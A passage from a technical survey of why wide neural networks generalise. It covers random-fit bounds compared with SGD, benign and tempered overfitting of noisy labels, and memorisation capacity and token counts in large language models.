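Together these conditions fix d·W0 + W weights, so a random network is a perfect copy with probability at least Q^(−(d·W0 + W)). Guess and check will on average meet such a copy within Q^(d·W0 + W) draws, and a copy fits any training set. The method is therefore choosing from a list of roughly that length, drawn before anyone looked at the data. A network with test error above ε fits N examples with probability at most e^(−εN), so bad networks on the list are unlikely to survive once N exceeds the logarithm of its length divided by ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

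test error ≤ ((d·W0 + W)·ln Q + 3 ln(2/δ)) / N.

For N = 60,000, d = 784, W0 = 10, weights of two bits (Q = 4) and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Width W | Bound for a random fit | Bound if all weights count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 181 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1,814 |

The bound in the middle column stays informative for networks with millions of weights. It still weakens as the network gets wider, because each unused neuron needs an output weight of exactly zero, and it is vacuous beyond about 35,000 neurons. In deeper networks, width weakens the bound more unless each neuron also has its own scaling factor, so that a single zero can switch the neuron off.

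The argument also implies that the share of bad networks among all perfect fits shrinks exponentially as N grows, so an algorithm would have to strongly favour those networks to generalise badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports consistent measurements. Solutions that fit the training set but had been made to generalise poorly occupied much smaller volumes than ordinary ones, which could explain why they do not turn up in practice. The SGD runs that did reach bad fits had started from networks that had memorised random labels.

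The weak point is the assumption that a small perfect network exists. ResNet50, an image classifier, has a test error of about 25% on ImageNet. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that a bound of this kind would match that error if a network with 5% as many channels per layer as ResNet50, about 159,000 parameters, made no mistakes, but nobody knows whether such a network exists.

### Continuous weights and wrong labels

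With continuous weights, the probability of copying a small network exactly is zero, so the count above fails. Buzaglo and colleagues gave a version for two-layer networks that relies on a margin assumption. In *Deep lifts* (October 2026), Madhow and Wang cover deep ReLU networks. They draw the weights of a network with D layers of width W uniformly from a bounded interval, conditional on fitting the data to within a small tolerance. They assume that some network with D0 layers of width W0 comes within half that tolerance of the true function everywhere.

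The weights that connect the copied neurons now only have to lie close to those of the small network. Each remaining neuron gets a very negative threshold and near-zero weights from the copied neurons, which keeps it switched off. Everything that leaves a switched-off neuron is multiplied by zero, so those weights are free. Of the W² weights in a layer, only about W0·W are constrained. How tightly depends on depth, because a small change in an early layer can grow by a constant factor in every later one. The allowed intervals may then have to shrink exponentially with D0, and since the bound contains the logarithm of their size, this adds a factor of D0. The probability that the random fit is wrong by more than the tolerance is, up to logarithms and a factor for the input dimension, at most of order

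W0·D0·W·D / N.

The VC dimension of the full class is of order W²D², again up to logarithms. For a small network with two layers of width 10 inside one with ten layers of width 1,000, the new quantity is 200,000, while W²D² is 100 million. The new quantity is much smaller, but it is still more than three times the number of training images in MNIST.

Madhow and Wang also let an adversary change m of the N training labels by a bounded amount. The random fit must reproduce the wrong labels, while the error still measures its distance from the true function. To show that enough good fits remain, they attach narrow spikes to the small network, one at each altered point, and count the networks close to the result. The bound becomes

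W·(W0·D + m)·D0 / N.

If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error bound stops falling at about W times that share. With W = 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is vacuous, so the theorem is useful only when the share of wrong labels is well below 1/W. All these bounds grow with width, whereas the bound Yu and colleagues prove for loss minimisers falls.

### Random fits against SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment of Chiang and colleagues and found a flaw in the comparison. The original experiment had used starting weights for SGD drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large give large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the labels are right, and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting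 weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for random fits. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, SGD averaged 96.3%. The accuracy of the random fits did not change, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change its predictions.

These numbers give some support to both accounts. Guessing would give 50%, so fitting 16 images with a random network of this kind added about 33 points without any optimiser, and SGD added about 13 more. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from the random fits, it improved almost all of them.

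They then varied the width and depth of the networks, with up to 32 training images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10. With SGD, wider networks were more accurate in every case. Random fits were about equally accurate at all widths, apart from a slight gain in one architecture on CIFAR10, and the probability that a random network fits the data did not change with width. With more layers, random fits got worse, and SGD got worse or stayed the same. On these tiny training sets, then, the benefit of width came from SGD.

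### A case where width ruins the random fit

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that width can make random fits useless. They study matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, and its width is their inner dimension. In their experiments, the matrix was 5 by 5 and there were 15 measurements, which left 10 of the 25 dimensions undetermined. The true matrix had rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Nine numbers describe such a matrix, so 15 measurements give a method biased toward low rank enough information to find it.

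In a very wide random factorisation, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries approach independent Gaussian numbers and the preference for low rank disappears. The measured part of the matrix then carries no information about the rest, so conditioning on a good fit does not improve the unmeasured part. Alexander and colleagues prove that the difference between the random fit and a random draw that ignores the data shrinks to zero as the width W grows, at least as fast as 1/√W for Gaussian weights. An earlier theorem they cite shows that gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case, and in their experiments it did so at every width they tried with linear and tanh activations.

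Depth helps the random fit in matrix factorisation. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep factorisation is biased towards low-rank answers even before it is fitted to data. For a rank-one target and linear activation, the probability that a random fit is bad falls like 1/D, where D is the depth. Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts random fits on images, which suggests that the effect of depth depends on whether random networks of a given shape resemble the true function.

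The theorem about width assumes an anti-symmetric activation such as tanh and a fitting tolerance that stays fixed as the width grows. It doesn't cover ReLU, which may be why Peleg and Hein saw no decline. Very wide random ReLU networks still give correlated outputs for different images, so the training labels remain informative about new images.

### More training examples

Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein and got a conflicting result: typical fits often matched or beat well-tuned SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested training set sizes in between. Guess and check takes far too long with hundreds of examples, so the study used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm walks randomly through weight settings, avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited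 often. This lets it estimate how many settings have each combination. The longest runs took 645 hours. Every weight was either +1 or −1. The base network had a hidden layer of 64 neurons, the wider one had 128, and the deeper one had an extra convolutional layer.

These are the test accuracies in percent on ten classes of digits (MNIST) and of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). "Random" is the most common accuracy among settings that fit the training set, GD uses the whole training set at each step, and SGD uses small batches:

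| Training examples | Network | MNIST random | MNIST GD | MNIST SGD | Fashion random | Fashion GD | Fashion SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
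| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient training did better in every row. Its lead shrank in every case from 30 to 300 examples, for instance from 30 points to 17 for GD with the base network on MNIST. The trend is less clear from 300 to 600 examples, where GD's lead shrank in five of six cases but SGD's grew in three of six. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

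That conclusion depends partly on measuring GD's lead in percentage points, because the gap has less room to be large as accuracy rises. In the base network on MNIST, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. Measured by this ratio, GD's lead grew with more examples for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Training on 600 examples with two-valued weights is also very different from ordinary training.

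Random fits in the wider network were 0.8 to 2.4 points more accurate than in the base network in five of the six comparisons, and about equally accurate in the sixth. By contrast, Peleg and Hein found that accuracy stayed flat as width increased, and in matrix factorisation it collapsed. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the choice of networks and data.

### Why the guarantee for minimisers survives

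Yu and colleagues prove a bound that improves with width for every loss minimiser, even though random fits can get worse with width. This is possible because a random fit only has to get the signs right on the training set, while a cross-entropy minimiser must also have nearly the largest margins that the weight limits allow.

In the earlier example with two inputs, three neurons make one copy of the small network. At width 900, a stack of 300 copies has a margin of at least 300 on every example, and a minimiser must reach a loss at least as low as the stack's. A network of the same width with all its weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 adds up 900 terms of random sign, which mostly cancel, and its output at the point (0.6, 0.6) is typically about 9. At width 90,000, the stack's margin is at least 30,000 and the random network's output is typically about 93. The complexity of the full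 class and the minimiser's margins both grow in proportion to the width W, so their ratio stays fixed. A random network's outputs grow only like √W, so the same argument gives a weaker bound for it as W grows. Minimisers are a vanishing share of the perfect fits in a wide network, so the behaviour of the typical fit is no evidence about them.

Ordinary training ends somewhere between the two. Peleg and Hein found that margins, measured relative to how steeply the network's output changes with its input, rose strongly with width under SGD but only slightly for random fits. When they trained their narrowest network on 400 images, its test accuracy showed that good weights existed at that width too, although SGD did not find them from a handful of images. Whether another optimiser could find them without the extra width is an open question.

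## When is it harmless to fit noisy labels exactly?

The guarantee of Yu and colleagues assumes that every label is correct. Many datasets contain wrong labels or measurements with random error, and a wide network trained to nearly zero loss fits those errors too. The damage depends on whether fitting a wrong label on one photograph also makes the network misclassify similar photographs. Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits every noisy label and its error on new data still approaches the best possible as the training set grows.

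### Why no guarantee can cover every distribution

Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, prove that a wide network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still learn nothing useful. Their wide network is the sum of many small sigmoid networks, with all weights trained by gradient descent on squared error. If different inputs are not extremely close together, then with probability at least 1 − 1/N the training error ends within 1/(N ln N) of the lowest value any function could reach. Even with one input coordinate and only two layers of two neurons in each small network, the theorem uses N³⁷ small networks.

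For every large enough N, there is nevertheless a distribution on which this network has an expected squared error of at least 1/6, although the true function is zero everywhere. The inputs are N evenly spaced points, each with probability 1/N, and a separate coin flip sets each label to +1 or −1. A sample of N examples contains about 63% of the points. If a point appears once, a near-perfect fit must output about +1 or −1 there, so its squared error is about 1. If a point appears j times, the best fit is the average of j coin flips, and the expected square of that average is 1/j. New inputs come from the same N points, so these errors contribute about 0.48 to the expected squared error. The printed proof drops a factor of ½ and so establishes only about half of the stated bound, but this direct calculation confirms the result.

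Any method that nearly minimises the training error fails in the same way, not just neural networks. But the number of points has to grow with the training set size N. On a fixed set of M points, each point would have about N/M labels, the average of those labels would approach zero as N grows, and the squared error would fall roughly as M/N.

Other work had already shown that a method can fit noisy data exactly and still learn at the best possible rate. Kohler and Krzyżak explain that their result is compatible with this earlier one, which assumes that the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. Under that assumption, new inputs almost never coincide with training inputs, so a predictor can fit each noisy label with a spike too narrow to have much effect on test error, like the bumps that Lin and colleagues add to a good network. But when each training point has probability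 1/N, new inputs can land exactly on a training point, however narrow the spike there. A guarantee for exact fits to noisy labels therefore has to assume something about the inputs.

### How weak directions absorb noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out what that assumption must be for the minimum-norm solution, the smallest weight vector that fits every label. In the isotropic model from the double descent section, having many features reduces the error from noise but also loses most of the signal. When inputs vary a lot in a few directions and a little in many others, the solution can keep the signal and still have little error from noise.

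Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Two "effective ranks" describe what remains after removing the k strongest directions:

r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k).

If M equal variances remain, both numbers are M. If the remaining variances are unequal, both are smaller than the number of directions, because a few of them dominate. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bN, where b is a constant. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, as long as k* is below a fixed fraction of N, the noise adds an excess error of

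σ² · (k*/N + N/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors above and below. If k* is larger than that, the excess error is at least a constant share of σ². The constants depend only on the shape of the input distribution, but the paper gives no values for them, so the formula shows how the cost scales without fixing its exact size.

Take N = 100 examples, one direction with variance 1 and 10,000 directions with variance 0.001. With nothing removed, r₀ = (1 + 10)/1 = 11, which is far below 100. With the strong direction removed, r₁ = R₁ = 10,000. So k* = 1 (for any b up to 100), and the noise cost is about

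σ² · (1/100 + 100/10,000) = 0.02σ².

One term comes from the strong direction, where the model estimates one coefficient from 100 noisy labels, as ordinary regression would, which adds σ²/100 to the squared error. The other comes from the weak directions, where the model fits the rest of the noise. Each training input has a weak component whose squared length is about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the weak components of two different inputs are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about 0.1. To fit an error e in one label, the model can add e/10 times that input's weak component to the weights. This changes the prediction by e on that example and by about e/100 on any other input. On a new input, the 100 small corrections have random signs and add up to about 0.1σ, which is a squared error of 0.01σ².

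The weak directions have to outnumber the examples by a wide margin. The table keeps their total variance at 10 and varies their number. Its last column uses a sharper approximation, which *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) takes as its starting point. In this approximation, κ is the number for which the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) equals N, and D is the sum of the squares of the same fractions. The noise then adds about σ²·D/(N − D) to the test error.

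| Weak directions | k*/N + N/R, with k* = 1 | Noise cost, sharper formula |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.51σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.12σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.020σ² | 0.018σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.011σ² | 0.009σ² |

Fitting the noise adds as much test error as the noise itself when there are twice as many weak directions as examples, but less than 2% as much when there are a hundred times as many.

The weak directions also shrink the fitted signal, much like a ridge penalty of κ, which is about 0.1 here. If the true weight is 1 in the strong direction and 0 elsewhere, the fitted weight in the strong direction is about 0.91, and the lost signal adds 0.008 to the error. But if each weak direction had a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.001, the model could fit the signal through them as easily as the noise. The fitted weight in the strong direction would drop to 0.09, and the lost signal would add 0.83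 to the error. Bartlett and colleagues therefore call a sequence of problems benign when r₀/N, k*/N and N/R_{k*} all go to zero. There must be many weak directions, but their total variance must be small compared with N times the largest variance.

These two demands conflict, and a spectrum can meet both more easily if it changes as N grows. Suppose first that the spectrum is fixed, and that the inputs have infinitely many directions with variances k^(−α)·ln^(−β)(k + 1). Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is then benign only if α = 1 and β > 1, where the variances shrink barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Even at α = 1.01 they shrink too fast. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the inputs have finitely many directions and that number grows faster than N. In that case, even if the main variances shrink exponentially, adding a little equal noise to every coordinate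 makes overfitting benign, provided that the noise's total variance is small compared with N but not exponentially small.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

In most real tasks, the number of input coordinates stays the same while the dataset grows. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their test error under noisy labels as the dataset grows without bound in this way.

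| Class | Test error as N grows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | approaches the best possible | kernel regression with a fixed ridge penalty |
| Tempered | settles at a finite level above the best | nearest neighbour; ReLU and Laplace kernels with no penalty |
| Catastrophic | grows without limit, or reaches the error of guessing in classification | Gaussian kernel with no penalty; regression at the interpolation threshold |

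For kernel regression with no penalty, the class depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, since they play the role of the variances λᵢ in linear regression. If λᵢ = i^(−α) with α above 1, the sum D is a fixed share of N, 1 − 1/α, and the formula σ²·D/(N − D) gives an excess error of (α − 1)σ² however much data there is. Overfitting should be benign if the eigenvalues shrink more slowly than any such power, and catastrophic if they shrink faster. Mallinar and colleagues show this for particular examples on each side and leave the general rule open. Their results rely on a formula from statistical physics that lacks a full proof but closely matches their simulations.

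The ReLU neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide ReLU networks in the kernel regime, has α = 1 + 1/d when the data fill a d-dimensional region, so its excess error from fitting noise is σ²/d. This is σ² on a line, 0.1σ² in ten dimensions, and about 0.001σ² in 784 dimensions. The excess error is small in high dimensions, but for any fixed dimension, more data never removes it. If the data lie on a surface, d is the dimension of that surface, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

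With the Gaussian kernel, a higher input dimension only delays the failure. Mallinar and colleagues trained it on pure noise and found that adding input dimensions lowered the test error at a given training set size N and made it start to diverge at a larger N. A method can therefore look harmless on the available data and still be catastrophic as N goes to infinity.

### When an infinite model with almost no penalty is best

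Benign overfitting means that exact fitting does no harm. In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) ask when exact fitting is the best choice. They study ridge regression on random features, the same kind of model as in Belkin and colleagues' double descent experiment, with the number of features as the width.

Simon and colleagues first show that, with the best ridge penalty at each size, adding features or examples never raises the expected test error, and it strictly lowers the error if the features can represent any part of the target. An infinite number of features is therefore best. A finite set of random features is a noisy approximation to the infinite kernel, and adding features reduces that noise. The theorem extends a result by Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues for isotropic inputs. It does not contradict their counterexample, in which more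 data raised the test error, because it assumes that the features behave like independent Gaussian variables and that the noise does not depend on the input. The counterexample violates both assumptions. Simon and colleagues' formula for the error is an approximation, but it agreed with experiments on CIFAR10 images using only 256 training examples.

For the infinite model, they then ask how large the best penalty is. They assume that the kernel's eigenvalues shrink as i^(−α) and the squared coefficients of the target function along the same directions as i^(−β). A larger β means that more of the target lies in directions the kernel learns early, so the task is easier. Let the relative noise be the noise variance divided by the test error that the unpenalised model would have with no noise. A penalty of zero is best, in the limit of many examples, exactly when

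relative noise ≤ (β − α) / (α(α − 1)).

If α = 1.3 and β = 1.6, the right-hand side is 0.77, so even fairly noisy labels are worth fitting exactly. But the noise-free error in the denominator shrinks as N^(−0.6). Suppose it is 0.1 with 1,000 examples. Zero penalty is then best for noise variances up to 0.077. With a million examples, the noise-free error is 0.0016 and the limit drops to 0.0012. Labels with a noise variance of 0.01 are therefore worth fitting exactly in the small dataset but not in the large one, where the variance is eight times the limit. With enough data, any fixed amount of noise makes some penalty worthwhile, which agrees with the finding that the unpenalised kernel is tempered.

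Simon and colleagues tested this with a convolutional neural tangent kernel on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR10. On the original labels, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. When they added label noise, the best model no longer fitted the training set exactly. They measured the two exponents on each dataset and used them to predict closely how test error changes with the strength of the penalty. Their predictions for the original labels needed no noise term, so nearly exact fitting seems to work on these benchmarks largely because the labels are clean.

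They call near-interpolation "obligatory" in such cases, since any stronger penalty raises the test error by a constant factor. But the increase that the theorem guarantees can be small. For α = 1.3, a model whose training error is a quarter of its test error is guaranteed only to be at least 1.3% worse than the best.

### Neural networks trained on noisy labels

In experiments, ordinary deep networks fall in the tempered class. Mallinar and colleagues sorted CIFAR10 images into animals and vehicles, flipped a share of the labels, and trained a wide residual network to zero training error. As they added training images, the test error settled above the best possible level. With many training images, each extra percentage point of flipped labels added about one point of test error, as it does for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the wrong labels.

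When networks were trained to tell zeros from ones in the SVHN house numbers, stopping at the best moment gave a test error that approached zero as N grew, even with many flipped labels. The same networks trained to interpolation settled at a higher error. In a smaller experiment, a network with four layers of 500 neurons was trained on a target equal to the constant 1 plus noise of variance 1. It quickly came close to the best possible test error. Once its training error had fallen below the noise variance, it could lower that error further only by fitting noise, and its test error rose for the rest of training.

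Theorems about benign overfitting in trained networks cover more special data. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, consider two clusters of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with opposite labels. An adversary may flip a small constant share η of the labels. The network has one hidden layer of any width and an activation that always increases, a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights on cross-entropy. With high probability, the network ends up classifying every training example as labelled, including the wrong ones, and its test error is at most

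η + 2e^(−N‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where C is a constant. New data contain the same share of wrong labels, so no classifier can do much better than η when the flips are random.

As in linear regression, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the network can fit a wrong label with little effect on its predictions for other inputs. Frei and colleagues prove that the losses of all the training examples fall at roughly the same rate. A few hard-to-fit wrong labels therefore cannot dominate the later updates, and the correctly labelled majority keeps pushing the weights towards μ. The weights move far from their starting values, so this result does not depend on the kernel regime.

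The main limitation is that the input dimension d must be at least C·N²·ln(N/δ) for N examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Even with C = 1 and δ = 0.05, 60,000 examples need about 50 billion input coordinates, and 784 coordinates allow only 11 examples. The theorem also shows no benefit from width. It holds even for a single neuron, because a flat boundary separates the clusters. For random fits with corrupted labels, Madhow and Wang's bound weakens as the network gets wider.

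### Other optimisers and small changes to the data

Most of this theory concerns the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent on a linear model finds it. Popular optimisers such as Adam favour other solutions. In several settings, Adam selects the weights whose largest absolute value is smallest. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove that minimising many other measures of weight size can also give benign overfitting, and without assuming Gaussian inputs. The conditions differ, however. With M weak directions of variance s² and a fixed set of strong ones, their conditions are roughly

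- s²M much smaller than N, and N much smaller than M, for the sum of squares;
- s²M² much smaller than N, and N much smaller than M, for the largest absolute weight.

The example with 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 meets the conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights, since s²M = 10 and N = 100, but not those for minimising the largest weight, since s²M² = 100,000. Spreading a tiny weight over all the weak directions barely raises the largest weight, so the model can fit even the true signal that way. For σ² = 0.2, Barzilai and Shamir's approximation gives a weight of only about 0.04 on the strong direction, where the true weight is 1. Fitting the same noisy data exactly can therefore be nearly harmless with gradient descent but very harmful with an optimiser that prefers small maximum weights.

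The distribution of the inputs can matter even when their variances stay the same. Earlier work found benign overfitting with Gaussian inputs for solutions that minimise the sum of absolute weights, which favours having few non-zero weights. Barzilai and Shamir prove that if each coordinate is instead a random sign times a fixed size, the excess error can grow at least as fast as σ²·ln N.

A small change in the variances can also greatly increase the test error that label noise adds. In the example, κ is about 0.1, and neither the strong direction nor the weak ones have variances near it. Raising 100 of the 10,000 weak variances from 0.001 to 0.1 increases this error tenfold, from 0.018σ² to 0.19σ², because the model starts to use those 100 directions heavily and they are too few to spread the noise thinly. Only the ratios between the weak variances matter for this. If the weak variances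 were 0.00001 and the raised ones 0.001, the change would be a thousandth of the largest variance, and the error would still rise to 0.19σ². Imanov and colleagues prove more generally that a change that becomes negligible relative to the whole covariance matrix can turn a vanishing error from noise into one of about 0.17σ².

Large changes to the covariance matrix, on the other hand, can be harmless. Imanov and colleagues prove that adding k new directions changes D/N by at most 3k/N, however large their variances are. An eigenvalue's influence on the error caused by noise shrinks exponentially with its distance from κ on a logarithmic scale. In one experiment, a single step of feature learning changed the size of a two-layer network's feature covariance more than a hundredfold but changed D/N by less than 0.04. To decide whether overfitting will be benign, one therefore has to know how many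 directions have variances close to κ, and a rough estimate of the covariance matrix is not enough.

Benign overfitting can also disappear when a learner combines two groups of measurements. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, construct regression problems in which the excess error vanishes with either group alone but not with both together. They also show that if each group meets a certain condition on its eigenvalues, the combined input meets it too and is benign. No such rule exists for classification, where two harmful inputs can even become benign when combined.

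### How far are these settings from real data?

The usual objection to this theory is that it proves benign overfitting only for unrealistic data. This objection is strongest against theorems that need more dimensions than examples. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, while the theorem of Frei and colleagues needs a dimension that grows faster than the square of the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own work. A very wide network has a huge number of features, and their variances can shrink slowly, as benign overfitting requires. But their proof needs the components of the inputs to be independent, and the features of a wide network are not.

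The objection is weaker against the results on kernels with a fixed dimension. Those results predict tempered overfitting, which deep networks do show when trained on real images with added label noise. Simon and colleagues also used measured exponents to predict the effect of regularisation on real image datasets, which is a harder test than predicting only whether test error rises or falls. But the datasets were of moderate size, and Simon and colleagues used a fixed kernel, so these successes do not show that networks which learn their features follow the same formulas.

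The negative results are also artificial. Kohler and Krzyżak rely on a set of possible inputs that grows in proportion to the training set, with labels that carry no information. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so real networks have more room to fit a wrong label locally than this example allows. Their result shows that exact fitting cannot be safe on every distribution, but not that it will fail badly on a typical one.

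Many explanations of benign overfitting appeal to simplicity, because training finds a fit with small weights and a simple model should predict well. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to good test accuracy. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no theorem does this for the simplicity of an individual model, and that these explanations therefore rely on an unstated assumption that nobody has justified.

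Small weights alone do not make it harmless to fit noisy labels exactly. In the worked example, label noise adds either 0.009σ² or 1.00σ² to the test error of the minimum-norm solution, depending only on how many directions share the weak variance. Bartlett and colleagues give a theorem that applies once the variances are known, so the hidden assumption about the data can be stated and, in principle, checked for a given task. If the labels are noisy and we don't know whether the assumption holds, the evidence favours early stopping or a tuned penalty, which come close to the best possible error in both the kernel theory and the image experiments.

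## Does width still help in today's large language models?

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text. Its width is the length of the vector each layer uses to represent a token. Wider models still predict better when they have enough text and computing power, but for a different reason than in double descent. Even the largest open models have too few parameters to fit their training text exactly, so they are below the interpolation threshold. In this range, extra width helps mainly by letting a model represent more of the patterns in the text.

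### More tokens than parameters

Every token in the training text is something to predict, so N here is the number of training tokens. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 32 gigabytes, and its 15 trillion training tokens about 7 terabytes. The developers of some larger open models, whose weights anyone can download, have published similar figures in their technical reports:

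| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network (37 billion and 32 billion parameters respectively). If we count only those parameters, the ratios rise to 400 and about 480 training tokens per parameter. By contrast, the small Inception network that memorised random labels on CIFAR10 had 33 parameters for every training image.

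### Reading the text once

The classifiers in the double descent experiments were trained on the same images hundreds or thousands of times, until they classified all of them correctly. A language model is trained on most of its text only once. The loss on each new batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on fresh text from the same source, and each update follows an estimate of that expected loss's gradient. In classification on a fixed dataset, updates follow the gradient of the training loss, which can keep falling while the test loss rises.

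When training makes only one pass over the data, too little data means too few updates. The model never reaches a stage where it fits all the training data and the algorithm determines which of many perfect fits it learns.

A perfect fit would also make a language model do badly on new text, because most passages could continue in several ways and the model would give a probability of 1 to the continuation it had seen. The theorem of Yu and colleagues does not cover language modeling, because it requires classes that never overlap and a training loss close to its global minimum.

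Two parts of training are closer to the older setting. Web text contains duplicates, which the model sees many times and can memorise. After pretraining, developers often fine-tune the model on a much smaller curated dataset, where the parameters can easily outnumber the examples.

### How much can a model memorise?

Token counts alone do not show whether a model could fit its text, because one parameter may store several bits and a predictable token takes very few. Morris and colleagues measured storage directly by training small Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and the tokens are independent, so a model can predict them only by storing them. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, the token takes 1 bit to encode instead of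 11, so the model has stored the other 10.

Morris and colleagues trained models with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters for a million steps each. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off, and they took this maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 whole sequences. Across models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

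The constant depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to a family of much smaller Transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. A linear classifier, as in the model of Farné and colleagues, can fit two random labels, or 2 bits, per weight.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits. A fit to the losses of many language models, discussed below, suggests that about 2.6 bits per token remain unpredictable however good the model is. Fitting its 15 trillion training tokens exactly would therefore take about 39 trillion bits, or about 1,350 times its capacity. The ratio is 28 for Llama 3.1 405B, 16 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for Kimi K2. These estimates extrapolate the 3.6-bit figure from tiny models, but a smaller figure would only widen the gap.

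Older models came much closer to being able to store their training text. DeepMind's Gopher, published in 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the same estimate, it could store 1.0 trillion bits, while its training text contained about 0.8 trillion unpredictable bits. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it could have stored only about 0.2 trillion. In either case, one pass through the text would not have filled that capacity.

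Morris and colleagues then trained on real text with duplicates removed. Because a model can also learn general patterns from real text, they counted as memorised only what it predicted better than a strong reference model trained on far more text. For each model size, they increased the amount of data. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity, typically at around 100,000 sequences. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, and that this sharing makes it generalise.

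This is double descent as the amount of data varies, and the model generalises better on the side of the peak where it is too small to memorise the dataset. Morris and colleagues can also locate the peak more precisely than Nakkiran and colleagues could with effective model complexity, because they can measure both the dataset's size and the model's capacity in bits.

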